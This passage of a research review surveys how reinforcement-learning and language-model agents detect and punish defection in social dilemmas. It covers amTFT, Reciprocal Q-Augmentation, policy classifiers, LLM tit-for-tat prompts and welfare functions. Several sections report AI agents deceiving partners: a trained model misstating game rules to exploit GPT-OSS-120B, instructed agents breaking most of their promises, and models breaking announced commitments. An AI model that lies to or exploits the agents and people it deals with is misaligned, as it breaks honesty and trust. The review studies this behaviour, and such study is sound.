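Rollouts depend on both cooperative policies as well as on the simulator and the partner's reward function. Even an accurate simulation can produce a debit when the partner hasn't defected, because the debit compares the partner with C₂ as trained, mistakes included. Suppose C₂ sometimes walks past a coin of its own colour. A partner that picks up the coin earns more than C₂ would have, so it incurs a debit, although it has taken nothing from anyone. This could not happen with a perfect C₂, which would already recommend any move that helped one player and harmed nobody, because such a move raises the summed reward. A partner that plays better than an imperfect C₂ can therefore accumulate debits without defecting.

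### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

An agent that negotiates with strangers usually won't know their reward function or have policies trained for their side. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) describes an agent that observes its partner's actions but uses only its own rewards. Like amTFT, the agent has two trained policies and a hand-written rule for switching between them, but it implements them differently.

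The first learned part is a model of the partner. One network condenses the history of both players' moves into a few numbers, and another uses these to predict how the partner would respond to each move the agent might make. The agent also learns an ordinary Q function for itself, Q(s, own move, partner's move). It then estimates how well the partner is doing by reading this function with the places exchanged, as if it stood in the partner's shoes:

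Q_C = Q(s, own move, partner's move) + α · Q(s, predicted reply, own move)

Training on Q_C yields a cooperative policy. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same formula yields a policy that tries to hurt the partner, where amTFT's D₁ merely ignores the partner's interests. (This α is the weight on the partner's supposed interests, not amTFT's punishment multiplier.)

Morri and colleagues call the result "a crude approximation" of the players' combined reward. The approximation assumes that the partner has the same moves and similar incentives, meaning that the payoffs may differ in size but not in order. The formula swaps the players' moves but leaves the state s unchanged, which is harmless in a matrix game. On a board, it would value the partner's predicted move as if the agent made it from its own square, unless the software also swaps the players' positions.

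The switch is a cumulative-sum test, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s to detect when a process has changed. On each cooperative step the agent updates a total G:

G = max(0, previous G + δ)

δ = expected Q_C if the partner had moved as the agent's own cooperative policy would, minus Q_C for the partner's actual move

Here δ is a shortfall in value, not the discount factor. When G passes a threshold, the agent resets G to 0, plays its hostile policy for K steps, and then cooperates again. The designer chooses the threshold and K.

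The value of δ reflects only the agent's own expected loss from the partner's move, even though its formula contains Q_C, which also weighs the partner's interests. The second term of Q_C depends on the agent's move and the predicted reply, neither of which changes with what the partner actually did, so it cancels in the subtraction. The model of the partner still shapes the cooperative policy used as the standard, but it has no direct effect on δ.

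An example that counts only immediate payoffs shows how the test behaves. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. Suppose the agent's cooperative policy is somewhat random and cooperates 95 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is then 2.85. Each defection adds 2.85 to G and each cooperative move subtracts 0.15, so 19 cooperative moves cancel one defection. If the policy cooperated 99 per cent of the time, it would take 99. The randomness left in the trained policy therefore sets the rate of forgiveness, which the written rule doesn't specify.

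With the 95 per cent policy and a threshold of 5, a partner could defect in every twentieth round forever without being punished. But a partner that played exactly like the agent's own cooperative policy could still be punished, since two chance defections with no more than four cooperative rounds between them would be enough. The floor at zero contributes to this by erasing the credit from past good behaviour. It also prevents a partner from building up credit to offset later defections. amTFT's total has no floor, so a partner could build up such credit whenever its moves earned it less than C₂'s would have.

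### How well the switching agent did

Morri and colleagues tested the agent against PPO, a standard learning algorithm that had failed to cooperate with copies of itself. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other matrix games. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number finishes 4 points ahead. The table shows the two players' average combined reward per round.

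| | Best possible | PPO with PPO | Always-cooperative agent with PPO | Switching agent, trained beforehand, with PPO | Switching agent, still learning, with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Without the switch, PPO exploited the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PPO earned 3.7 per round and the agent earned 0.7. With the switch, the players reached the best possible total in both games with only two moves. This is good evidence that the written switch matters, because the comparison removes the switch but keeps the cooperative training.

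The matrix game provides weaker evidence about the learned Q function. It has only a handful of outcomes, and a partner that begins by defecting supplies plenty of examples of defection, so amTFT's problem of missing examples of theft hardly arises. The problem could return in a larger game once the partner started cooperating, because defections would then become rare in the recent data and the Q function could drift. In the version that is still learning, the Q function also changes during the game, so the same move by the partner may count as a serious defection early in training and a minor one later.

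The one richer environment was CleanUp-Lite, a grid of 4 by 5 squares with an orchard and a river. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Dirt in the river slows the growth of apples, and cleaning it earns nothing. Players can also zap each other, which puts the target out of action for five rounds. The always-cooperative agent paired with PPO earned the highest combined reward, 18, compared with 16 for the switching agent paired with PPO and 14 for two PPO learners. With five runs each and margins of 2 to 5 points, the order is uncertain, but there is no sign that switching helped overall. PPO did clean somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, which attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, roughly twice as many as the always-cooperative agent.

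Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment is less useful where the main difficulty is dividing up the work. Their method may add to the problem because it judges the partner against the agent's own cooperative policy. If the best plan is for one player to clean while the other picks, the right move for the partner is often not the one the agent would make. The method is also limited to two players. They propose having the agent learn when to switch and for how long, which would replace the last readable part of the design with another network.

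### Gain to the partner or loss to oneself

Both designs add up a difference between two values and punish when the total passes a threshold, but they would often give different measures of how bad a move was. The figures for single moves in this table are immediate payoffs. Morri and colleagues did not test their agent in Coins, so its Coins entry is calculated from the formula.

| | amTFT | Reciprocal Q-Augmentation |
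|---|---|---|
| What the total measures | the partner's gain | the agent's own loss |
| One defection in Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 |
| One stolen coin in Coins | 1 | 2 |
| Standard of good behaviour | a policy trained for the partner's side | the agent's own cooperative policy |
| Are the partner's rewards needed? | yes | no |
| Length of punishment | calculated | fixed at K steps |

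The loss measure has the advantage of not penalizing a partner for skill. If the partner collects a coin of its own that C₂ would have missed, the agent loses nothing. The measure also reacts to spite, as Tang and colleagues' agent does. But it treats an unlucky or incompetent partner like a malicious one, because it counts a blunder that loses the agent 2 points the same as a theft. amTFT would not penalize the blunder, because the partner gains nothing from it.

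Some agents also don't estimate the value of single moves. The agent in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) receives rewards based on an estimate of how sociable its partner has been. The agent in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2018) uses only the rewards it has received.

A punishment deters a partner only if the partner loses more from being punished than it gained by cheating. An agent that knows only its own loss therefore can't calculate how long the punishment must last. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer can work out this length, K, from the payoffs. The partner gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 points, compared with cooperation, in each later round of mutual defection, so almost any K will do. If the partner gained 10 points by cheating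 and lost only 0.1 in each punished turn, K would have to exceed 100, and the agent couldn't work this out from its own rewards.

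## Classifiers that label the partner's behaviour

Some reciprocating agents use a network to label the partner's behaviour as cooperative or defecting, without estimating what each move was worth. The hand-written rule takes this label as input, much as tit-for-tat took a 0 or 1 from the tournament software. But a network trained to detect "defection" may detect a harmful act, the kind of policy that produces such acts, or an intention to cheat on a particular occasion.

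Two cases in Coins show that the harm an act does may not match the player's policy or intention. If the controls sometimes fail, a cooperative player may land on the agent's coin by accident, which does harm even though neither the policy nor the intention is bad. A selfish player may also head for the agent's coin, intending to steal it, but do no harm because the agent gets there first.

| | Harmful act? | Policy | Intention to steal? |
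|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft | yes | selfish | yes |
| Accidental theft | yes | cooperative | no |
| Failed theft | no | selfish | yes |
| Selfish player collects its own coin | no | selfish | no |

The debit in amTFT measures acts, so it rises by 1 after the accident and barely changes after the failed theft. A classifier that accurately judged policies would count the failed theft and not the accident, but it needs a longer record of the partner's play and may trigger punishment of a partner that has not yet harmed anyone. Intentions are the hardest to judge, because different intentions can produce the same move. Researchers can study them by adding random slips to a game and recording the move each player chose before the slip.

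### A network that recognises policies

In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a network to recognise policies in two small video games. In Fruit Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove a player from the board for 20 frames, and defecting means firing often at the rival. In Apple-Pear, the board holds one apple and one pear. Each player gets 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for every step. A cooperative player leaves the other's favourite alone.

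Wang and colleagues trained a cooperative and a defecting policy by changing the weight on each player's reward. They then recorded games and labelled each recording 1 if the player had used the cooperative policy and 0 if the defecting one. The label depended only on the policy, not on what happened in the recording.

The detector is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of screens and carries a summary forward from each to the next. It outputs the estimated probability that the cooperative policy produced the sequence. The sequences contained 3 to 8 screens in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Fruit Gathering. During training, the network also learned to reconstruct the screens, which helped it pick out useful features.

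Some recordings are ambiguous however good the network is. An Apple-Pear player standing beside its favourite fruit will take it under either policy, so the same few screens can appear with both labels. The best output for such a recording lies between the two labels, and its value depends on how heavily training weights each kind of error. Wang and colleagues made errors on defecting recordings count twice as much as errors on cooperative ones, so training pushes the output for a recording equally common under both policies towards 1/3 instead of 1/2.

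To test the detector on partners between the two extremes, they blended the policies:

blended policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × defecting policy

The weight w is the partner's "cooperation degree". If the cooperative policy fires the beam with probability 0.02 in some position and the defecting policy with probability 0.42, a partner with w = 0.3 fires with probability 0.30. The degrees only rank partners, so a partner at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

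The network was trained only on the two extremes, but its average output rose almost linearly as w went from 0 to 1. The line varied with the agent's own policy, because a partner's behaviour depends partly on how the agent treats it. For instance, an agent that keeps zapping its partner will see less of that partner. So Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of the agent's policies. During play, the agent uses the line for the policy closest to its current one to convert the network's output into a cooperation degree.

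The written part of the agent is a continuous version of tit-for-tat:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest detected degree

The agent adds a small bonus to this estimate to encourage cooperation, then plays the blend of its two policies that has the resulting degree of cooperation. Two such agents reached full cooperation from every starting point, including mutual defection. They did so quickly in Apple-Pear, partly because of the ambiguity described above. A defector that happened to be near its favourite fruit looked cooperative, so the other player cooperated in response.

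The detector became less accurate when the partner switched policies quickly. In Fruit Gathering, the agent used the last 50 screens as input and updated its estimate with α = 0.02. Even if the network recognised a switch immediately, the estimate would take 35 steps to move halfway to its new value, and for the first 50 steps the input would still include screens from before the switch. A partner that changes every 100 steps often switches again before the agent has adjusted. The agent still earned more against switching partners than an unconditional cooperator did, and the pair together earned more than when the agent always defected.

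All the test partners were blends of the two policies that had produced the training data. The near-linear outputs are therefore evidence that the network can place a partner between those two policies. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it recognises a partner that was trained by another method, is incompetent, or cheats in a new way. They report that the main cue in Fruit Gathering was how often a player fired the beam. The network might therefore mistake a partner that starved its rival without firing for a cooperator, and one that fired harmlessly into empty space for a defector.

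### Testing whether a partner is learning to cooperate

A partner that is still learning has no fixed policy to recognise. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) built an agent for this case called learning tit-for-tat. It checks whether its partner is following a cooperative learning method, meaning one that trains on the sum of both players' rewards.

The check compares how well two models predict the partner's recent moves. One is a model of a cooperative learner, which the agent trains alongside its own policies. The other is a flexible network fitted directly to the partner's behaviour. If the flexible network predicts the moves clearly better, the agent concludes that the partner is not learning to cooperate. It then punishes the partner for one episode of 20 steps, using a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward.

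To decide whether the flexible network is clearly better, the agent resamples the recent moves many times and compares the two models on each sample. The flexible network must win in more than a fraction q of the samples, where q is a hand-written cut-off such as 0.95 or 0.55. The agent also averages the result over several episodes.

This test brings back a problem that amTFT's debit avoids. Even in a game as simple as Coins, small errors in a network's ratings could make the punishment rule treat an innocent partner as a defector. Two equally short routes to a coin have the same true value, but a network may rate them at 1.00 and 1.05. The modelled learner's probability of picking an action grows exponentially with the action's rating, and more steeply as the learner explores less. At a late stage it might favour the higher-rated route by nearly 150 to 1, so a partner that took the other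 route would look like a defector. Clifton and Riché mention this danger in a footnote. Their hand-written correction replaces ratings within 0.25 of one another with their average, which makes the two routes equally likely.

They also built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it predicts the agent will not detect the selfish act. The table gives average payoffs per step over 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The exploiter in the last column assumes q is 0.95.

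| Agent's test | Against a copy of itself (agent, partner) | Against the exploiter (agent, exploiter) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, q = 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Cautious, q = 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

An agent using the sensitive test punished the exploiter severely, but two such agents did worse together than two using the cautious test, probably because of false alarms. The cautious test allowed some exploitation at first. All the pairings settled into mutual cooperation by the end of training, so the choice of q mattered mainly in the early stages.

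The test covers only cooperative learners that use the same kind of algorithm as the agent. A partner that learned to cooperate by a different method could fit this model badly, and the agent could punish it for that even if it never took anything from anyone.

### A network that scores harmful acts

The judge that Tang and colleagues use in Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation detects acts. It does not need examples that someone has labelled as defections, because its training target is the punisher's own reward. For each position, the network learns a probability for every action open to the partner, and training maximises

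expected harm to the punisher + β × entropy

Harm is the punisher's reward with the sign reversed. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and β sets the weight of the entropy term. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−r/β), where r is the punisher's reward when the partner takes that action. Without the entropy term, the network would put all its probability on the action that harms the punisher most.

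In an example position in Coins, one of the partner's four moves steals the punisher's coin, so the punisher loses 2 points, and the other three change nothing. With β = 1, the theft gets a probability of 0.71 and the harmless moves about 0.10 each. The hand-written cut-off is 0.25 for four actions, so only the theft counts as a defection. The size of the penalty is the action's probability divided by the highest probability in that position. This ratio is 1 for the theft, so the partner receives the full penalty.

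The four probabilities add up to 1, so unless they are all equal, at least one is above the 0.25 cut-off. Suppose no coin is near and the network, through small errors, outputs 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The formula then treats the first move as a defection and applies the full fine, because that move is rated the worst available. The penalty therefore measures how bad an action is compared with the alternatives in the same position, and only weakly reflects how much harm it does.

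The same thing happens when actions really do differ in severity. Tang and colleagues modified a stag-hunting game so that players could hunt hares in three ways, each more damaging than the last. The formula correctly ranked the three, with penalties of 0.36, 0.54 and 1. In the ordinary version, where nothing worse is available, it would give the mildest of the three a penalty of 1.

The trained agent seldom punished partners that always cooperated, at least in the stag hunt and a public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. Needless fines would be harder to spot in Coins, because the published totals leave out both the fines and what the agent loses by imposing them.

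In Tang and colleagues' three other games, as in Coins, the agents needed the trained predictor but not the rule that makes punishment rarer. The researchers removed the predictor by replacing it with an untrained network with random weights, and removed the rule by fixing the probability of punishment at 1. The table shows the combined reward of agents of the same kind playing together. In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow benefits all four players but reduces the reward of the one who does it. In Foraging, some of the twelve players can take forbidden berries, but doing so permanently lowers the value of the common ones.

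| | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Random network as predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 61 |
| Probability of punishment fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

When a random predictor replaced the trained one, the agents in Coins earned about as much as two agents that freely take each other's coins. This is strong evidence that the agents depend on the trained predictor, but not that the predictor is opaque. Random labels would presumably do as much damage if they replaced a single readable rule, such as "the partner stepped on my coin". Measuring opacity would require a different experiment that tests how well a reader can predict the labels.

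In the bottom row, the adaptive probability made almost no difference because these partners were also learning and soon stopped defecting, which left little to punish. Against a scripted partner that never stops defecting, an agent without the adaptive rule keeps punishing at a loss to itself and with no effect. The complete agent sets its probability of punishing to 1 minus the share of past time windows in which punishment failed to reduce defections. If the partner defects throughout, this probability falls to 0.1 after ten windows, because the first window counts as a success by default.

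But this written rule takes its count of defections from the trained predictor. If the predictor kept labelling harmless moves as defections, the count would not fall however well the partner behaved, and the agent would gradually stop punishing real defections too.

Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of imperfect estimates of cooperation more directly. They gave two agents the same hand-written tit-for-tat rule, but one received the true degree of its partners' cooperation and the other estimated it from Q values. On their scale, using estimates lowered the partner's incentive to cooperate from 14.5 to −7.7 and the agent's safety from −0.4 to −13.2.

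### Language models instructed to reciprocate

A designer can now write the reciprocity rule in ordinary English and give it to a language model. This makes the rule easier to read than the formulas above, but leaves more of the judging to the model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wrote tit-for-tat instructions for three games, each requiring more judgement than the last.

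In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the instruction is to copy the other player's last move, A or B, so the model has nothing to interpret. In the next game, two players divide hats, books and balls, and both can see how much each item is worth to the other. The instruction defines cooperating as leaving each item to the player who values it more, and defecting as claiming everything. The model has to work out from those values whether the partner cooperated or defected.

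The last game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two must split ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages about their hands, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Afterwards both see the hands and proposals. The model's instruction is to defect if the partner "lied or defected in the previous round".

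In the prompt, a cooperator with the losing hand asks for no coins and a defector asks for all ten. There is no rule for a partner who asks for four, says nothing about its hand, or reports its hand truthfully and then claims that scissors beat rock. The model has to settle each of these cases, and a reader of the prompt can't tell how it will do so.

The instructed model behaved much like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the two richer games it did not cooperate robustly, unlike models that Piche and colleagues had trained to reciprocate. Detecting lies was not the only difficulty, because the model also failed in the second game, where the values are public and nobody can lie about them. But the comparison uses average rewards, which don't show how often the model misjudged its partner and how often it judged correctly but failed to carry out the instruction.

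The false claim about scissors comes from an experiment in which Piche and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model run at a low reasoning setting. The small model learned to misstate which hand wins and to ask for more coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted, even though its prompt contained the rules. Its reasoning was mostly arithmetic and did not consider deception. It had not been told to reciprocate, but a tit-for-tat instruction would not help a model that fails to notice the lie.

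*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes one such judgement. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, and everyone saves money when everyone bids lower. The prompt told the model to match low bids and added, "If they exploit you, punish them by bidding high in the next round." In one game the model bid 0.1 and its partner bid 0.2. The model did not punish the partner. It wrote that the partner had come down from 0.5, had not yet seen the bid of 0.1, and would probably match it next time.

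A value-based judge could easily have reached the opposite verdict. If the partner valued the resource as the model did, bidding 0.2 earned it 1.13, which is 0.23 more than the 0.90 it would have earned by matching. The model earned 0.57 instead of 0.90. By either measure from the previous section, the bid of 0.2 deviated from matching at 0.1. The model excused the bid because of what the partner knew at the time, which is a judgement about intention. This was arguably the wiser response, but the prompt does not require it because it does not define "exploit".

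### How often language models misjudge a partner

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured how well a model recognises its partner's policy. They tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion parameters, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They showed the model the last ten rounds and told it to act in its best long-run interest, without telling it to reciprocate. In 250 games against five fixed strategies, they interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence and had it pick the partner's strategy from a list and choose a move. In the table, "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

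| Partner | Correctly identified, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best move, before and after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's moves against every partner except tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, it hardly changed how often the model identified the strategy correctly, and it halved the probability that the model cooperated, which was the best move. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model's final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning.

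Some of these errors were unavoidable. Once the model and a tit-for-tat partner have both defected for ten rounds, the visible record looks the same as a game against a partner that always defects. The only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see how the partner responds. Instead, the model grew more likely to defect as the game went on, which produced more of the misleading evidence and was partly why it treated a reciprocator as a cheat.

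These results concern policies. Every move in the game was already labelled "Cooperate" or "Defect", so there was no doubt about what the partner had done. A model that only copied the partner's last move would not need to identify the partner at all. The difficulty arises when the model is instructed to judge the partner's character, or does so without being asked.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models played in a tournament against 240 established strategies and did about as well as the best of them. When a partner switched strategy, the models responded within a few rounds. Noticing a change in behaviour is easier than identifying the policy behind it, but it may be enough for many reciprocity rules.

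A designer can also add a hand-written rule that checks the model's judgements. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model describe the other player's strategy, goals or competence in plain words, then predict its next behaviour from each description. A correct prediction moves a description's score 30 per cent of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30 per cent of the way towards −1. The agent treats a description as validated once its score reaches 0.7. A description that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, and one wrong prediction always brings it back below 0.7.

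This test is demanding, and anyone can read it, but when no description passes, the agent by default plans with the newest one. The test also measures only how well a description predicts the partner's behaviour. "Greedy" and "clumsy" may predict the same next move equally well, although a reciprocity rule might call for punishing a greedy partner and being patient with a clumsy one.

### Accidents, promises and lies

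A second study, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), examines the hardest distinction, between an accident and a deliberate defection. Its agents ran on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the software reversed 10 per cent of all moves at random. The prompt warned that a player might sometimes take an unintended action. Nobody told the agents to play tit-for-tat, but those with a neutral prompt played in a way that resembled its harsher variants.

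These neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection only 9 per cent of the time without messages, and 22 per cent of the time when they could send each other one sentence per round. Players can use a message to explain that a defection was a slip or to announce a return to cooperation, which they cannot do through moves alone.

This works only if the messages are honest. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent, and their messages contained almost no information about what they would do next. Such agents could easily exploit a partner that forgives every defection followed by an apology.

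A classifier that judges promises also has to work across large differences in how common lying is. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often language models broke announced commitments in several games. A Llama model broke 10 per cent of its commitments in a game about a shared resource and 99 per cent in a game about whether to go to a crowded bar. A GPT model broke 97 per cent in the first round of a public goods game and 5 per cent in the tenth.

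The reliability of an accusation depends on both the classifier's error rates and how often partners break their promises. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of broken promises and wrongly flags 5 per cent of kept ones. If partners break a tenth of their promises, then out of 1,000 promises it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so one accusation in three is false. With the same classifier and the same written rule, false accusations almost disappear if partners break nearly all their promises.

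Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tried to distinguish planned betrayals from defections caused by the random reversals, in rounds where a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate. A classifier given the text of the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance. One given the numbers inside the network at the moment of decision separated the two perfectly, although the data included only 25 accidental defections. An ordinary partner cannot see those numbers and must judge from the moves and messages.

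## Trained policies for cooperating and for punishing

amTFT's written rule determines when the agent switches between cooperating and punishing, but training determines what it does in either mode. So even if the agent judged its partner's behavior perfectly, a reader would still be unsure how the agent behaves, and two agents that follow the same rule and mean to cooperate can end up punishing each other.

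### Who cleans and who eats

Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem that a partner gains nothing by cheating amTFT assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that player 1's half of one cooperative pair works with player 2's half of any other. They also assume that every such pair divides the total reward in the same way. Both assumptions can fail in Cleanup, the larger game that CleanUp-Lite simplifies. In Cleanup, someone has to clean the river for apples to grow, but players earn points only by picking apples.

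Suppose two companies each train a pair of players for the highest total reward. In one pair, player 1 cleans and player 2 eats. In the other, they do the reverse. Each pair does well on its own, but mixing them can go wrong:

| | Player 2 learned to eat | Player 2 learned to clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 learned to clean** | apples grow, player 2 eats them | apples grow, nobody eats them |
| **Player 1 learned to eat** | the river fouls, apples stop growing | apples grow, player 1 eats them |

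Two amTFT agents would also punish each other if both had learned to eat. Each agent's cooperative policy has its partner clean, so a partner that picks apples instead incurs a debit. If both had learned to clean, they would keep the river clean but earn no points, and neither would punish the other, because a partner gains nothing by cleaning when it could be eating.

Training does produce such lopsided pairs. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained two players in Cleanup ten times, giving each the average of both players' rewards. In all ten runs, one player did the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. On a scale from 0 (one player gets everything) to 1 (equal shares), these pairs averaged 0.06. Morri and colleagues saw a similar result in CleanUp-Lite. Players trained with QMIX, an algorithm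 that trains on the total reward, scored well as a pair but divided the points very unequally.

Wei and colleagues also trained players on an objective that gave weight to equality. Both players then cleaned in nine runs out of ten when the cleaning tool failed half the time, and in six out of ten when it always worked. These pairs together earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs trained on the group's reward, so the latter had not found the best policies for the group. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that training on the summed reward is equivalent to one controller operating both players, which brings the usual guarantees of convergence. But the players Wei and colleagues trained on the group's reward learned separately, each seeing only part of the map, and settled on worse policies. A designer who doesn't know the best possible total for a game may not notice this.

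The choice of objective matters as much as the training run. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent improved the instructions and tools of a second language model, which wrote programs for ten players in the game Cleanup. In the four runs that aimed for the highest total reward, the agent favoured fixed roles, with some players always cleaning. In the four that aimed to help the worst-off player, it always added a way to share the work. Three of these used a rota, and in the fourth all ten players switched between cleaning and picking at the same time. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the worst-off player's reward rose from −211 to 290 (players lose a point for cleaning in this version), while the total fell only from 3.20 to 3.16 per step.

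Taking turns and keeping fixed roles are both reasonable meanings of "cooperate". But a player that expects turns would treat a permanent apple-picker as defecting, and one trained for fixed roles might do the same to a cleaner who sometimes picks apples. Gallego gave every player the same program, so these clashes could not arise. Fixed roles can also develop without being trained. In the river game of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where language models pursue their own rewards, cleaning became concentrated among fewer players over successive trials for nearly every model.

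### The Grim agent

Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament included Grim, an agent with the same trained policies as amTFT and an even shorter rule. If the partner ever takes a different action from the one Grim's cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner, Grim plays selfishly for the rest of the game. Someone who knew the rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma would expect two Grim agents to cooperate forever. The table gives each player's average score when both use the same strategy.

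| | Coins | Pong Player's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two pure cooperators | 68 | −1 |
| Two amTFT agents | 63 | −2 |
| Two Grim agents | 2 | −7 |
| Two pure defectors | 2 | −7 |

Two Grim agents did no better than two pure defectors. Grim also earned 109 points in Coins against an unconditional cooperator, the same as a pure defector did, so it must have started defecting almost at once.

This happens because cooperators in Coins often choose different but equally harmless moves. If two cooperators choose the same move 90 per cent of the time, only 12 per cent of games will go 20 moves without a mismatch, and Lerer and Peysakhovich's training games lasted 500 moves on average. The problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it has only one way to cooperate.

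amTFT's debit avoids it too, but can still count against a partner that earns more for itself by following a different idea of a fair division.

### Two standards of fairness

A welfare function combines the players' expected rewards into one number that training maximises. Lerer and Peysakhovich used the sum, and they note that a designer can substitute another function without changing the rest of the algorithm. Stastny and colleagues compare several welfare functions in the earlier one-state game, where matching choices give the players either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. The players could also choose between these two outcomes by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average.

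| Welfare function | First option | Second option | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (the smaller reward) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (the two rewards multiplied) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

All three functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names changes nothing, yet each leads to a different choice. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one option and 2 and 3 for the other, a coin toss would be acceptable under all three. The disagreement therefore comes from the asymmetry of the game. A training run can also change the standard by accident. The policies that Stastny and colleagues discarded had in effect learned the egalitarian standard.

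They then paired amTFT agents that used the same written rule but had trained on different welfare functions. One trained on the total, and the other on

total reward − β × expected gap between the players' recent rewards

where β sets how much inequality counts. In the one-state game, the agents chose different options and earned nothing, but neither punished the other. The partner's choice brought it 0 when it could have had a positive reward by matching, so its debit was negative. The rule had no response to a partner that was hurting both of them by following another standard.

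In the asymmetric version of Coins, which has joint and solo coins, the same disagreement did lead to punishment. A partner that takes a solo coin for the sake of fairness gains immediately, so the agent that maximises only total reward records a debit. Stastny and colleagues had trained the punishing policy to minimise the partner's reward, which it could do by standing still so that nobody got the joint coin.

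The score of 0.12 for clashing standards applies to only one way of assigning them. When the players swapped standards, the score was 0.92. This is probably because only the player who gets less from the joint coin has a fairness claim to the solo coin. That player claims the coin and is punished by its partner if it was trained on equality, but never claims it if it was trained on the total.

Their remedy is a "norm-adaptive" agent, which accepts several standards. It has a hand-written list of welfare functions and a cooperative policy for each. When the partner departs from the current standard, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks a standard at random from its list and keeps cooperating. It punishes only if it detects defection. The table gives the scores in the asymmetric version of Coins.

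| First player accepts | Second player accepts the total | Second player accepts equality | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making just one player flexible raises the bad pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it is. The list also makes the agent easier to understand, because a reader can see which standards it will tolerate. But the agent may still mistake a partner for a defector if the partner's standard is reasonable but missing from the list.

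A flexible agent is also easier to exploit. If it accepts both standards and its partner accepts only equality, the pair will follow equality. In the one-state game, the player who could have had 4 points would then get only 2. A company that expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn one.

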